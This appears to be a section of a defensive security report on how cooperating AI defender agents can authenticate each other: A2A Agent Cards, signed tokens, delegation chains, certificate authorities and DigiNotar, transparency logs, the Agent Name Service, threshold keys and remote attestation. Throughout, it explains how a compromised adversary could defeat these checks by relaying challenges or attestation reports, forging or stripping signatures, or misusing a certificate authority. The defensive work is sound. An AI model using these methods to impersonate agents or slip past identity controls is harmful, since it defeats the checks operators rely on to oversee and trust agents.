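A message authentication code (MAC) is a function whose output, the tag, nobody can predict without the key K. If the adversary changes a message, the tag no longer matches. Without the counter, the adversary could still deliver a genuine message twice, for instance by repeating B's "cut off server 12" after B has told A to reconnect it.

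If the handshake stopped after step 2, A would know it was talking to B, but B would not know who A was. Web browsing usually works like this, with only the site authenticating itself through TLS (Transport Layer Security, the protocol behind secure web pages). In mutual TLS, both sides present certificates.

Defender agents each need to authenticate the other, and ordinary code should enforce this, because two agents in a test by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues agreed to skip one direction. Ordinary code would also be faster. In the researchers' prototype, looking up keys and executing code took less than 1% of the total time, and most of the rest was spent waiting for the models. The test measured how reliably cooperating agents complete a handshake. It included no attacker, so it doesn't show how often an adversary could succeed by intercepting and altering their messages.

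### Friend or foe

Air forces have dealt with a similar problem since the Second World War. In an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, a radar station or fighter sends a coded radio challenge, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. Modern military systems encrypt the exchange with secret keys that the friendly side distributes beforehand.

Although a correct answer to a challenge is good evidence that an agent is friendly, the lack of an answer is poor evidence that it is hostile. In April 1994, two US fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The helicopters' transponders were set to a code for a different area, so they did not answer the fighters' challenge on the local code. The fighter pilots then mistook them for Iraqi helicopters.

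Defender agents could be silent for many innocent reasons, such as an expired certificate, a crash, a lost connection, or an operator that never joined the scheme. Suppose A meets 1,000 unknown agents, 50 of which belong to the adversary and cannot answer. If only 10% of the other 950 also fail to answer, A has 145 silent agents, and 95 of them, about two thirds, are harmless. These numbers are invented, but an internet shutdown would probably silence far more than 10%. A can reasonably refuse to take orders from a silent agent, but it needs other evidence before attacking one.

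An adversary can also obtain a correct answer by relaying the challenge to a real friend. Suppose A, a hunter of the kind Vermeer described, finds an unknown process on an infected server. The process claims to be B, so A sends it a nonce. The process belongs to the adversary, which forwards the nonce to the real B on another machine. B sees a proper challenge from A and signs it, and the adversary returns the signature to A. The nonce is fresh and both names are right, so A leaves the process alone.

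Longer keys and more nonces would not help, because B did answer A's challenge. The session key K helps if A wants to exchange orders with B, because the adversary relaying the messages does not know K and can only delay or drop them. But the key does not help A determine whether the process it is dealing with is friendly, because the adversary needs only B's answer to the challenge.

One defence against this, called distance bounding, is to measure how long the answer takes. It works well over short distances with dedicated radio hardware, but poorly on the internet. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a relay to a machine 10 kilometres away adds only about a tenth of a millisecond to the round trip. A busy server's response time easily varies by more than that.

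A better defence for software is for B to sign a statement of where it is running, including the server and process number. A compares the statement with where it found the process, and an answer relayed from another machine does not match. But this works only if B is honest and knows its own location. A compromised B could sign any location the adversary wanted. The adversary can also relay a hardware attestation report, unless the report is tied to the connection it arrives on.

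### Agent Cards and what their signatures prove

Mutual TLS gives agents a good way to authenticate each other, but it does not provide a way for agent A to find agent B or learn what B can do. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) does both. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes it as an open standard for communication between independent agents, which may come from different vendors and hide their inner workings from each other. Google started the protocol. According to *How AI Agents Get Impersonated (and How to Stop It)*, a post by ZITADEL, which sells identity software, A2A has reached version 1.0 and has more than 150 supporting organisations.

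Under A2A, each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file at a standard location on its web server. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the required fields include a name, a description, a version, the addresses and protocols for reaching the agent, and a list of its skills. Login requirements, signatures and the provider field are optional, so a valid card may not name the organisation behind the agent, which is the information defender agents need most.

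A reads B's card before it has any reason to trust B, so the card is a good target for attackers. *Card Signing*, part of the manual for the agent-building framework AG2, describes how an attacker who alters or replaces the card could send A's calls to a different machine, remove a login requirement, or advertise skills that B lacks.

To sign a card, B first puts it into a canonical form with a fixed field order and spacing, because different spacing would change the hash. B then signs the result with its private key. The verifier rebuilds the canonical form and checks the signature. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, in version 1.0 the signature identifies the key, and the verifier fetches that key from a published set.

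Fetching the key is the weak point. If A accepts a key from any address that a card gives, an impostor can write a card in B's name, sign it with its own key, and give that key's address in the card. A therefore has to decide beforehand whose signatures to accept. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* makes the same point and adds that A needs a rule for revoked keys and cards.

An attacker could also remove the signature. The specification lets operators leave cards unsigned and advises clients to verify any signatures present. A client that checks only the signatures it finds would accept an unsigned forged card. Defender agents should refuse unsigned cards, and their operators would have to turn this on, because AG2's software leaves both signing and verification off by default.

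A valid signature from a key that A trusts shows who signed the card, but not that the card is true. B's skills, description and version are B's own claims, so the signature doesn't show A whether B is good at finding malicious code. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) compares the card to a business card, which anyone can print with "doctor" on it.

The signature also doesn't show that the machine answering A's calls belongs to the card's author. Red Hat is developing a remedy in Kagenti, a tool for managing agents on clusters of servers. When an agent starts, it gets a certificate from SPIRE, the workload-identity program, and a helper program signs the card with the matching key. Kagenti then checks that the certificate names the process allowed to serve that card. In strict mode, it marks a mismatched card as untrusted and can cut the agent off from the network. In audit mode, it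 only logs a warning and keeps trusting the card. Audit mode is sensible for a company still setting up its agents, but it would be a poor choice during an attack.

Red Hat says an attacker who compromises the system that builds the agent could insert an altered card into a genuine process and pass the check. Its developers are also considering signing cards at build time. The post describes a design and reports no trials against an attacker.

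By design, A2A does not specify what an authenticated agent may do. The card lists the credentials the agent accepts, and each operator must decide who may use which skill. Otsuka and colleagues therefore rated A2A only a partial solution. They found that it protects the integrity of cards but has gaps in how it handles consent and the lifetime and scope of access tokens.

### Tokens that a thief cannot use

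After logging in, software usually receives a token, a string it sends with each request. Most are bearer tokens, which anyone with a copy can use. Copies are easy to find. ZITADEL cites a count by the security company GitGuardian, which found 24,008 different secrets in 2025 in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. Of these, 2,117 still worked.

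A proof-of-possession token is tied to a private key. The agent has to sign something new with that key each time it uses the token, so a thief who finds the token in a log file can't use it. The main IETF proposal for agents, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, relies on tokens of this kind. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), who work at companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta, combine existing standards into a framework they call the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS) instead of inventing a protocol.

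In AIMS, B can hold a Workload Identity Token, which contains B's name and public key and is signed by B's own authority. With each request, B makes a short-lived proof token and signs it with its private key. The proof token lists the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of the identity token. A checks that it is the intended recipient, that the proof token has not expired, and that it has not seen the number before.

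Kasselman and colleagues do not list a hash of the message among the proof token's contents. In their alternative, HTTP Message Signatures, B signs the type of request, its target, a hash of the content and the identity token. This is the better choice for an order to cut off a server, because the signature would no longer match if someone changed the server's name on the way.

Signing individual requests matters because a TLS connection often ends before it reaches the other agent. Many companies put their servers behind a proxy that decrypts incoming traffic and forwards it over a new connection. A's handshake is then with the proxy, and an adversary that controls the proxy can alter messages even if both connections are secure. If A signs the request itself, the other agent can check the signature and detect changes. But the signature is not tied to one connection, so an attacker can copy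 the signed request and send it again elsewhere. Kasselman and colleagues warn of this and recommend short lifetimes, named recipients and nonces.

Answers need protection too. At a July 2026 meeting of the IETF working group on workload identity, Yaron Sheffer described how an attacker could take a genuine signed answer to one request and present it as the answer to another. A might ask whether server 12 is clean and receive B's "yes" about server 7. His draft now copies the request's nonce into the signature on the answer. Signing answers is still optional, and Jonathan Hoyland asked whether an attacker could strip the signature. Sheffer replied that this was up to whoever deploys the system, so defender agents would need to be set to reject unsigned answers.

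AIMS also requires operators to keep credentials away from the language model, so that nobody can talk the model into revealing them. This rule is sound and consistent with the lesson of the failed one-way handshake. But some of AIMS's other recommendations are too weak for an attack by a capable AI. It makes storing keys in protected hardware optional, and one of the SPIFFE credentials it accepts is a short-lived bearer token. Proof of possession also fails once the adversary controls B's process.

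The draft's security section was still unwritten in April. In the third revision, dated 6 July, it has two short paragraphs, which refer the reader to the security advice in the standards that AIMS combines. That advice covers each standard separately, and covers little of what goes wrong when agents from different companies use the standards together and an adversary has compromised some of those agents. The working group has since adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version.

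*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from Anthropic, adapts AIMS for platforms that run many agents for each customer. The other side sets up trust once, using the platform's published keys, and the platform then signs a statement for each agent. A would have to accept only one issuer for B's thousand copies, but this again makes that issuer's key a valuable target.

### An order that passes through three agents

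Secure connections are not enough when an agent passes on someone else's request. Suppose C is the agent of A's internet provider, which can block traffic to A's servers. A suspects that server 12 is infected and asks B to examine it. A also authorizes B to have C block the server for up to an hour if B confirms the infection. B examines the server and tells C to block it.

Suppose A and B have a perfect handshake, as do B and C, and B sends C an order that it says came from A. C can verify that B sent the order and that nobody changed it between B and C, but not that A asked for it. If B is compromised, it can invent an order from A to block every server A owns, while both connections remain secure. B could show C a message from A with its tag, but this wouldn't prove that A sent it, because B also knows the key it shares with A and could have computed the tag itself.

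A therefore has to sign its permission in a form that C can check. B adds its own signed order, which contains a hash of A's permission:

G1 = Sign(A's private key, H(A, B, "C may block server 12", 60 minutes, expiry, serial number))

G2 = Sign(B's private key, H(B, C, "block server 12", 30 minutes, expiry, H(G1)))

C receives the text of both statements with the signatures. It checks that A signed the permission, that the permission names B, and that B signed the order. It also checks that neither statement has expired and that it has not seen the serial number before. Finally, it checks that the order stays within the permission, which covers blocking server 12 for 30 minutes but not blocking it for two hours or blocking server 13. If B passed part of the job to another agent, C would apply the same test at each step.

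| What C wants to know | Two secure connections | Signed delegation chain |
|---|---|---|
| Did B send this order? | Yes | Yes |
| Did A allow it? | Only B's word | A's signature |
| Which server, and for how long? | Only B's word | The limits that A signed |
| Did B exceed its authority? | C cannot tell | C compares the order with the permission |
| Is server 12 infected? | Only B's word | Only B's word |

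A compromised B can still block server 12 for an hour without good reason or fail to report a real infection, but it cannot act on any other server. A could give B broader authority, such as permission to block any server that B considers infected. This would save time when the adversary is spreading quickly, but it would also let a compromised B block all of A's servers, so A should grant broader authority only for actions that are easy to undo.

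Common practice falls well short of this. ZITADEL distinguishes delegation, where the recipient sees both the agent and the party it acts for, from impersonation, where the recipient sees only that party. An agent that uses its employer's login is impersonating by design, and its actions appear in the logs as the employer's. An existing OAuth extension can name both parties in one token. Flanagan adds that knowing which software is making a request is very little help in deciding whether it is allowed to make it.

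AIMS recommends transaction tokens for requests that pass through several services. Each token is valid for one transaction with fixed details, so nobody can reuse it for a larger one. These tokens are mainly useful inside one organisation, as a speaker at the July meeting pointed out, whereas A, B and C belong to three different organisations. There are proposals to extend them beyond a single organisation.

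At the same meeting, Karthik Rampalli presented PEDIGREE, a proposal for checking delegation at every step. The problem, he said, is that helper agents use the credentials of the agent that created them, so the recipient cannot tell the agents apart, and one compromised coordinator can affect the whole chain. Two participants doubted the problem was so general. One asked how agents could share a credential that required proof of possession, and the other thought OAuth could already prevent the sharing. In September the group's mailing list at the IETF (2026) carried another individual draft, on verifiable delegation that narrows along a chain of AI agents. Both are still only proposals.

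Another participant objected that authority does not always narrow when a request moves from one organisation to another. A, for instance, has no rights over C's routers. It may only ask for its own server to be blocked, and C has to translate that request into changes on C's equipment. C can compare B's order with A's permission only if all three companies describe actions the same way. Operators would have to agree beforehand on a short list of actions, such as blocking one named server for a fixed time, and on who may ask for each.

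## Who vouches for the keys, and how a false voucher is detected

Every signature check described so far uses a public key that the verifier took from a certificate. If the certificate is false, the wrong agent passes the check. The defenders therefore need certificate authorities that are hard to take over, and a quick way to detect certificates that those authorities shouldn't have issued.

### From the root key to the agent

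A certificate authority rarely uses its most important key, the root key, to certify agents. It uses the root key to certify an intermediate authority, which then certifies the agents. The whole arrangement of keys, authorities and rules is a public key infrastructure (PKI). The chain for B's agent might consist of two certificates:

Certificate 1 = Sign(root key, H("B's issuing service", its public key, expiry date))

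Certificate 2 = Sign(issuing service's key, H("B's defender agent", its public key, expiry date))

B's agent sends both certificates in the handshake. A's agent checks certificate 1 with the root's public key, which it already has. It then checks certificate 2 with the issuing service's public key, which it takes from certificate 1. The rest of the handshake shows whether B's agent holds the private key that matches certificate 2.

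The intermediate authority lets the root key stay offline. B's issuing service signs certificates all day, so it needs a network connection, through which an attacker may reach it. The root key might sign a few times a year, so its owners can keep it in a safe. If the adversary takes over the issuing service, the owners can certify a new one without changing the root key that every other agent has installed.

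Until they do, the adversary can create as many key pairs as it likes and certify each of them as "B's defender agent". These impostors pass every handshake, because their signatures are correct, their nonces are fresh, and their chains end at a root that A accepts. The adversary doesn't need B's own authority, because in an ordinary PKI any accepted authority can certify any name. Web browsers accept more than a hundred root certificates, so everyone's security depends on the least secure authority.

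Operators can limit this damage with name constraints, which restrict an authority to certain names. If A accepts B's authority only for names under B's domain, an adversary that controls that authority can produce false B agents but no false C agents. Few authorities on the web have such limits, but a group of fifty operators could require them from the start.

### DigiNotar, 2011

In 2011, an intruder took over DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority whose certificates browsers accepted worldwide. DigiNotar also issued certificates for the Dutch government. The official investigation is *Black Tulip* (2012), by the Dutch security company Fox-IT.

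| Date in 2011 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 17 June | The intruder enters DigiNotar's public web servers | 0 |
| 1 July | The intruder reaches the network segment with the certificate servers | 14 |
| 10 July | The intruder issues the first false certificate | 23 |
| 19 July | DigiNotar notices, and revokes the false certificates it can find | 32 |
| 28 August | A Gmail user in Iran publicly reports a browser warning | 72 |
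| 3 September | The Dutch government and most browser makers withdraw their trust | 78 |
| 20 September | A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt | 95 |

DigiNotar had taken reasonable precautions. It had divided its network into 24 segments, and nobody could reach the certificate servers directly from the internet. The intruder tunnelled to them through other machines it had already compromised. The private keys were in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request but is built never to release its keys. The intruder didn't need to copy them. Staff had activated keys in the module with smartcards, which let anyone who controlled the servers sign with those keys. DigiNotar had no record of when staff had used most of the cards.

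Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates and warned that there might be more. One covered all of Google's subdomains. In August an attacker used it to pose as Google to users in Iran, probably by feeding false addresses to the servers that look up website names. Requests to check this certificate came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran.

DigiNotar had an automatic test that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records, but the test wasn't working when the intruder broke in. Staff repaired it on 19 July, and it immediately showed a mismatch. They revoked the false certificates they knew of and believed the problem was over, but they had missed the Google certificate. It came to light because Chrome made an extra check on Google's own sites using pinning, which means storing in advance which keys or authorities to expect for a particular name.

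Most of this would be far too slow against the adversary described earlier. Nine days passed between the first false certificate and the repaired test, enough time for GPT-6.2 Astra to make about fourteen consecutive runs of median length against AISI's hardest network. The public learned of the problem 40 days after that, and only because a user happened to post a warning on a support forum. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticises DigiNotar for not reporting the attack promptly to its customers or the authorities. The investigation covered about 400 disk images from 265 systems.

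The two automatic checks could work much faster. Software can compare issued certificates with orders every few seconds, if the records are on a machine the intruder can't alter. Pinning works on the first connection, and defender agents could easily use it because their operators can exchange the expected keys beforehand.

DigiNotar's logs were on the compromised servers and the intruder had tampered with them, so the absence of a suspicious entry did not show that a certificate was safe. The intruder might also have issued certificates that were identical to genuine ones except for the key. Fox-IT concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected authorities, so the genuine ones had to be rejected too. An adversary could therefore break into B's authority and deliberately let the other operators find out. They would have to stop trusting all of B's agents, which would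 cut those agents off even if the adversary created no impostors.

### A public log of certificates

DigiNotar's customers had no way to see which certificates it had issued in their names. Engineers at Google developed certificate transparency to fix this, and Chrome has required it for new web certificates since 2018. It works in five steps:

1. The authority sends each new certificate to a public log, and the log's operator returns a signed receipt.
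2. The log's software adds the certificate to the end of the list. The log is append-only, which means that nobody can remove or change an earlier entry without leaving evidence.
3. The software combines the hashes of all entries into one top hash, which the operator signs and publishes.
4. The certificate's owner presents evidence of the log entry together with the certificate, and the verifier refuses certificates without it.
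5. Monitors, which are programs run by companies or volunteers, read each new entry and look for certificates that nobody ordered.

On the web, the receipt in step 1 is usually only a promise to add the certificate to the log within 24 hours. Defender agents should require an inclusion proof, which shows that the certificate is already in the log.

The proof relies on a hash tree. Suppose the log has four certificates with hashes h1 to h4. The software hashes them in pairs, and then hashes the results:

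h12 = H(h1, h2)

h34 = H(h3, h4)

top hash = H(h12, h34)

If B's certificate is the third, B's agent sends A the certificate, h4 and h12. A computes h3 from the certificate, h34 from h3 and h4, and the top hash from h12 and h34. If the result matches the top hash the log's operator signed, the certificate is in the log.

A proof for a log of *n* entries needs log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up, which is two for four entries and 20 for a million. With SHA-256, those 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, whereas the hashes of all million entries would take up 32 megabytes. A's agent can check the proof without contacting the log if it has a recent signed top hash.

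Changing an old entry would change its hash and every hash above it, including the top one. A consistency proof, also short, shows that today's tree still contains yesterday's unchanged. But a dishonest operator could maintain two trees, showing A one with a false certificate and B one without it. Both trees would pass their consistency proofs, so A and B would discover the trick only by comparing top hashes. Defender agents should therefore include the latest top hash in their ordinary messages to one another.

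A transparency log exposes a false certificate but doesn't prevent one. A false certificate enters the log as easily as a genuine one, and its inclusion proof is just as valid. It is false because B never ordered it, and B is best placed to know that. Suppose the adversary certifies an impostor, B's monitor finds the entry a minute later, and B's staff need another fourteen minutes to confirm the fraud and warn the others. The impostor can give orders for those fifteen minutes. If the adversary has also taken B offline, the others may never be warned.

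Operators could block some false certificates before they are used by adding a waiting period, which certificate transparency doesn't require. A could refuse any new issuing service for B until its certificate had been in the log for a day without an objection from B. B couldn't then replace a compromised issuing service quickly, so it should register a few spares in advance and keep their keys offline. B would also need to sign objections with a separate offline key, or the adversary could object to genuine certificates.

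Logging only the issuing services would also keep individual defender agents off a public list, and monitors would not have to check thousands of certificates that each expire after an hour.

### The Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) applies these methods to AI agents. It builds on the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, describe how B would register an agent:

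1. B chooses a domain name for the agent, such as defender.b.example, and a version number. It sends both to a registration authority with a request for certificates.
2. The registration authority checks that B controls the domain, for example by asking B to publish a random string in the domain's DNS records.
3. B receives a server certificate for the domain from a public certificate authority, unless it already has one. It also receives an identity certificate from a private authority for a name that includes the version, such as ans://v1.0.0.defender.b.example.
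4. The registration authority enters the registration in a transparency log, and B adds a DNS record that points to the entry.

B must register a new version whenever it changes the agent's code or configuration. The name therefore refers to one version of an agent at one domain. B's thousand copies would share that name, so A couldn't tell the compromised copy 412 from the rest. B could give each copy its own subdomain, but a thousand registrations would take the registration authority an hour at the rate Courtney and colleagues set as a target.

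A client chooses one of three levels of checking. At Bronze, it checks only the ordinary certificate. At Silver, it also compares the certificate with a fingerprint in the domain's signed DNS records, and at Gold it checks the transparency log as well. An adversary that had taken over one public certificate authority would pass Bronze but fail Silver, unless it could also change B's DNS records.

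If the log is unreachable, the draft lets the client fall back to Silver and record the downgrade. This is sensible for an online shop, but an adversary could cause the downgrade by blocking A's connection to the log. B can attach the log's receipt to its published description so A can check the receipt offline. Defender agents should require this receipt and have no fallback.

Monitors in ANS compare each agent's current DNS records and description with the log. They can report a mismatch but can't revoke anything. The registration authority must not act on a single monitor's report, and has to verify the evidence itself. These rules stop a malicious monitor from getting genuine agents removed, but they add some delay. The draft's target for noticing a changed DNS record is 24 hours, longer than the median run against AISI's network. Its target for publishing a revocation is five minutes.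 The draft reports no measurements.

One company may run both the registration authority and the log. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that their cross-checks fail if the authority and the log collude, and propose publishing the top hash on a separate public ledger. That would stop the company from rewriting or backdating entries, but it wouldn't expose a new entry that was fraudulent from the start.

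An impostor can pass the domain check by registering a domain that resembles B's, because it does control that domain. Registrants can add an official company identifier, but the draft doesn't require one, so A has to know B's correct domain before first contact. ANS also doesn't show that the registered version is the one running, and the draft leaves that to future work.

When the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced its plans for ANS in June, it made the more ambitious claim that users could verify an agent's permissions and whether its code had changed. The project's own site, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, makes the narrower claim that ANS establishes identity and that applications decide what an agent may do, which is closer to the design in the April draft.

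ANS formally joined the Linux Foundation in November 2026 with eleven supporting organisations. It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* reports that AGNTCY, another project at the foundation, runs a directory of AI agents that can already check their ANS identities. People from GoDaddy, which sells domain names, hold three of the five seats on the steering committee. After the first election, due within twelve months, no company may hold half the seats. The specification has grown to seven documents, according to GoDaddy's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service* (2026), but the project's site still lists them as drafts under active development. The versions sent to the IETF have no formal standing there.

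Operators can already run the ANS reference software. Defenders would probably do best with a private version, which the April draft allows for a fixed group of partners. The group would control its own registration authority, log and private root.

### Splitting the root key

A transparency log helps only after someone has misused an authority, but threshold signing makes the misuse harder. The holders create *n* shares of a private key, and it takes any *k* of those shares to produce a signature. The complete key never has to exist in one place. Verifiers check an ordinary signature with a single public key, so A's software doesn't need to change.

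Take seven holders, five of whom must sign. If the adversary had a 10% chance of taking over each holder, independently of the others, its chance of getting at least five would be:

21 × 0.1^5 × 0.9^2 + 7 × 0.1^6 × 0.9 + 0.1^7 ≈ 0.00018

The adversary's chance of compromising at least five of the seven holders is about 1 in 5,700, compared with 1 in 10 for a key with a single holder. The 10% chance per holder is an invented figure, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that each holder is compromised independently. If five of the seven used the same signing software, and the adversary had a 10% chance of finding a flaw that opened all five, its overall chance would be at least 10%. The holders should therefore use different hardware, software and administrators. They should also not all use the same AI model to review requests, because one misleading document might fool every copy.

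A threshold protects the key, but the holders can still be tricked into using it. DigiNotar's intruder obtained signatures from a module without extracting its keys, and an adversary could similarly send all seven holders a convincing request to certify a false issuing service. Each holder has to confirm separately, preferably by phone or in person, that B made the request. The holders use the root key so rarely that this delay is tolerable.

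The threshold also makes signing harder for the defenders. If five of the seven holders must sign, the defenders can lose contact with two holders but not three. If an internet shutdown cut off each holder with a probability of 40%, independently, the group would be unable to sign 58% of the time, so it should certify the spare issuing services before a crisis.

### Rival companies and rival states

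Somebody still has to choose the holders. Companies and governments are building separate systems, so an agent with valid credentials in one may not be recognized in the other.

In June 2026 China announced the GB/Z 185-2026 series, seven documents on how agents connect. It did so partly because there is no international consensus on how to manage agents' identities, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026). The documents are guidance for now, but China's standards agency plans to make the identity codes mandatory after pilot tests. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European organisations, expects China to propose its protocols to international bodies later.

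The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains that registration providers verify each agent, give it a unique code and issue its credentials. Two agents must authenticate each other before they interact. The ministry considers foreign protocols such as A2A insufficient for China's needs. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a Chinese deployment in which CNNIC, the national registry for internet names and addresses, issues the identifiers and looks them up.

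Western efforts mostly build on DNS and are less centralised. Besides ANS, they include DNS-AID, which lets organisations publish their agents in their own DNS records. Help Net Security's *DNS-AID lets AI agents find and verify each other through DNS* (2026) explains that a chain of signatures links the DNS root to each agent's record. The US government's programme, NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, began in February 2026, according to Tech Times' *AI Agent Discovery Gets Open DNS Standard* (2026). DNS-AID has a single root too, though, and Beijing might hesitate to let its defender agents depend on a root key that ICANN, a Californian non-profit, manages.

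A single authority for everyone would be simplest for verifiers, because each agent would need only one root key. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) describes a prototype with one root service above several registries. The United States and China could share such a root by threshold signing. If each country held four of the eight key shares and signing required five, neither could sign alone. But either could stop all signing by withdrawing, which would be a serious weakness if the two began to suspect each other during a crisis.

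Mutual recognition requires less trust. Each side keeps its own root and signs a certificate for the other's, with a name constraint so that American agents would accept the Chinese root only for Chinese agents, and vice versa. An adversary that took over the Chinese root could not create false American agents, but it could still create false Chinese ones and use them to set the two countries against each other. *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026) proposes separate trust domains, each with its own root service, and treats connecting them without a global authority as a future addition.

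The two sides would also need a common format. A Chinese identity code and an ANS name are different kinds of identifier, so a verifier built for one may be unable to read the other even if it trusts the signature.

Some companies hope to solve first contact with machine-readable lists of trusted issuers. Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* describes such plans at Indicio, an identity company. Indicio has shown an AI agent verifying a person's credential, but mutual authentication between agents is still on its roadmap. Someone would also have to sign the list, and that signer would have as much power as a root authority.

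The most practical preparation is to exchange root keys directly before any crisis. The SHA-256 hash of a root key is 64 hexadecimal characters, so diplomats or security staff could hand it over on a card. The recipients could later check any copy of the key against it, even one that arrived over a compromised network. Fifty companies would need a separate exchange for every pair, but two national groups need only one in each direction. Companies could therefore share a root within their group, and the groups could recognise each other with name constraints. This requires no global authority or agreement between standards bodies, but each government would have to name the agents it will answer for, which some may be reluctant to do.

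### If the signature algorithm fails

All these arrangements assume that nobody can forge a signature without the private key. If the adversary learned to forge signatures made with a widely used algorithm, it could produce certificates from any root that used that algorithm, however many people held the key, and could also forge the log's signed top hashes. A large enough quantum computer would break the elliptic-curve signatures that ANS uses by default, and a mathematical discovery could conceivably do the same. Courtney and colleagues require software to support a change of algorithm, but the instruction to change would need a signature the defenders could still trust.

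One precaution is to sign every root and intermediate certificate with two unrelated algorithms and to accept a certificate only if both signatures are valid. One of the algorithms could be SLH-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024 and whose security rests on hash functions. If both algorithms failed, hashes exchanged on paper would still identify files the operators already had, but couldn't authenticate new messages. Agents could authenticate new messages using message authentication codes, with secret keys that their operators had exchanged in person. Such keys don't depend on signatures or on Diffie–Hellman, which a large enough quantum computer would break. Every pair of operators would need its own key, so they would probably reserve this method for a few essential orders.

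## Proving what software is running with remote attestation

A handshake shows A that the other party holds B's private key, but not which program is using it. B's agent can't prove what software it is running by sending a hash of that software, because anyone can copy a hash. The hash has to come from something that the adversary can't alter even with an administrator's password, and many modern server processors can supply such a hash.

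### How a processor reports what it has loaded

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates a program from the administrators of the machine it runs on. Administrators can normally read and change any program's memory, but in a TEE the processor encrypts that memory with keys that the machine's other software never receives. The main versions for servers, Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. They protect it from the hypervisor, the program that runs a server's virtual machines and that a cloud company's administrators control. A virtual machine with this protection is called a confidential virtual machine.

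Remote attestation lets A check from a distance what such a machine has loaded:

1. A sends B's agent a fresh nonce *N*.
2. B's agent passes *N* to the processor and asks for a report.
3. The processor looks up the measurement *M*, a hash that it made of the virtual machine's contents while loading them, and signs it together with the nonce: report = Sign(chip's key, H(*M*, *N*))
4. B's agent sends the report to A, with certificates for the chip's key.

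A then makes three checks described in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026). The signature must trace back through the certificates to the processor's maker, *M* must match a value A already trusts, and *N* must be the nonce A sent. B's software can supply any number as *N*, but it can't choose *M*.

The chip's maker is the root of trust for remote attestation. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical primer, AMD keeps its root key in hardware security modules and uses it only to certify one intermediate key per processor family. The intermediate key certifies each chip's own key, which the chip derives from secrets that AMD burned into it at manufacture. On Intel machines, small programs signed by Intel produce the attestation report in protected memory, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) traces the certificates back to an Intel service.

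AMD also ties each chip's signing key to the version of its firmware, the built-in software that produces the reports. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain that the chip starts from a root secret and hashes it again and again. Simplified to one layer of firmware, with versions numbered up to 255:

seed(255) = root secret

seed(*v*) = H(seed(*v* + 1))

Firmware version 20 receives seed(20) and derives its signing key from it. It can hash seed(20) to get seed(19), but it can't get seed(21), because nobody can run the hash function backwards. An adversary that exploits a flaw in version 20 can therefore forge reports for versions up to 20, but not for version 21, in which AMD has fixed the flaw. This protects A only if A rejects reports from version 20 and earlier.

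### Adding the GPU

Large AI models run mostly on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel, and the main processor's TEE doesn't cover them. NVIDIA added protection for its GPUs, called confidential computing, with the Hopper generation. NVIDIA has published few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed the system by watching how its parts communicate (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025).

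To work in this mode, the GPU needs a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. The virtual machine checks the GPU much as A checks the processor. It sends the GPU a nonce and receives a signed report with 64 records containing hashes of the GPU's firmware and settings. It follows a chain of five certificates to NVIDIA's root, asks NVIDIA whether any have been revoked, and compares the records with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. Afterwards, the virtual machine and the GPU encrypt the data that passes between them.

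A can ask for both reports, or for only the processor's if the approved software in the virtual machine won't load a model until the GPU has passed attestation. In *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), a separate service releases the keys that decrypt the model and its data only after checking both reports.

The revocation data and reference values both come from NVIDIA's online services, which an internet shutdown could cut off. Operators should store recent copies of both, though these may not include the latest revocations.

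### Borrowing an honest machine's report

An impostor can defeat the check described so far by relaying a report from another machine. Suppose the impostor runs on an ordinary server without a TEE, and A sends it a nonce. The impostor forwards the nonce to an honest machine running B's approved software. The honest machine returns a genuine report, as it would for anyone, and the impostor passes it on to A. The signature, measurement and nonce are all correct, so A wrongly concludes that the impostor is running B's software.

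To prevent this, B's agent creates its key pair inside the TEE and has the processor include the public key's hash in the report:

report = Sign(chip's key, H(*M*, *N*, H(B's public key)))

A then requires the other party to sign the handshake with the matching private key. The impostor can still forward the report, but it can't sign because the private key has never left the honest machine. *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega et al., 2026) uses the same method in a system that issues credentials from inside a TEE. The method works only if the approved software has no function that exports the private key, so whoever approves the software has to check that it doesn't.

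A still needs B's ordinary certificate, because the report shows what is running but not who is responsible for it. An adversary that had stolen B's software and weights could run them on a rented machine with a genuine TEE and get a genuine report with the right measurement, tied to the adversary's own key. B's issuing service should therefore require a report from one of B's own machines before it certifies a key, and A should check both the certificate and the report.

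### What the measurement has to include

The measurement *M* covers only what the processor loaded when the virtual machine started, which may be little more than an operating system. An agent also includes weights, a system prompt, tools, and the code that connects them. The adversary can change any part that *M* doesn't cover without A noticing.

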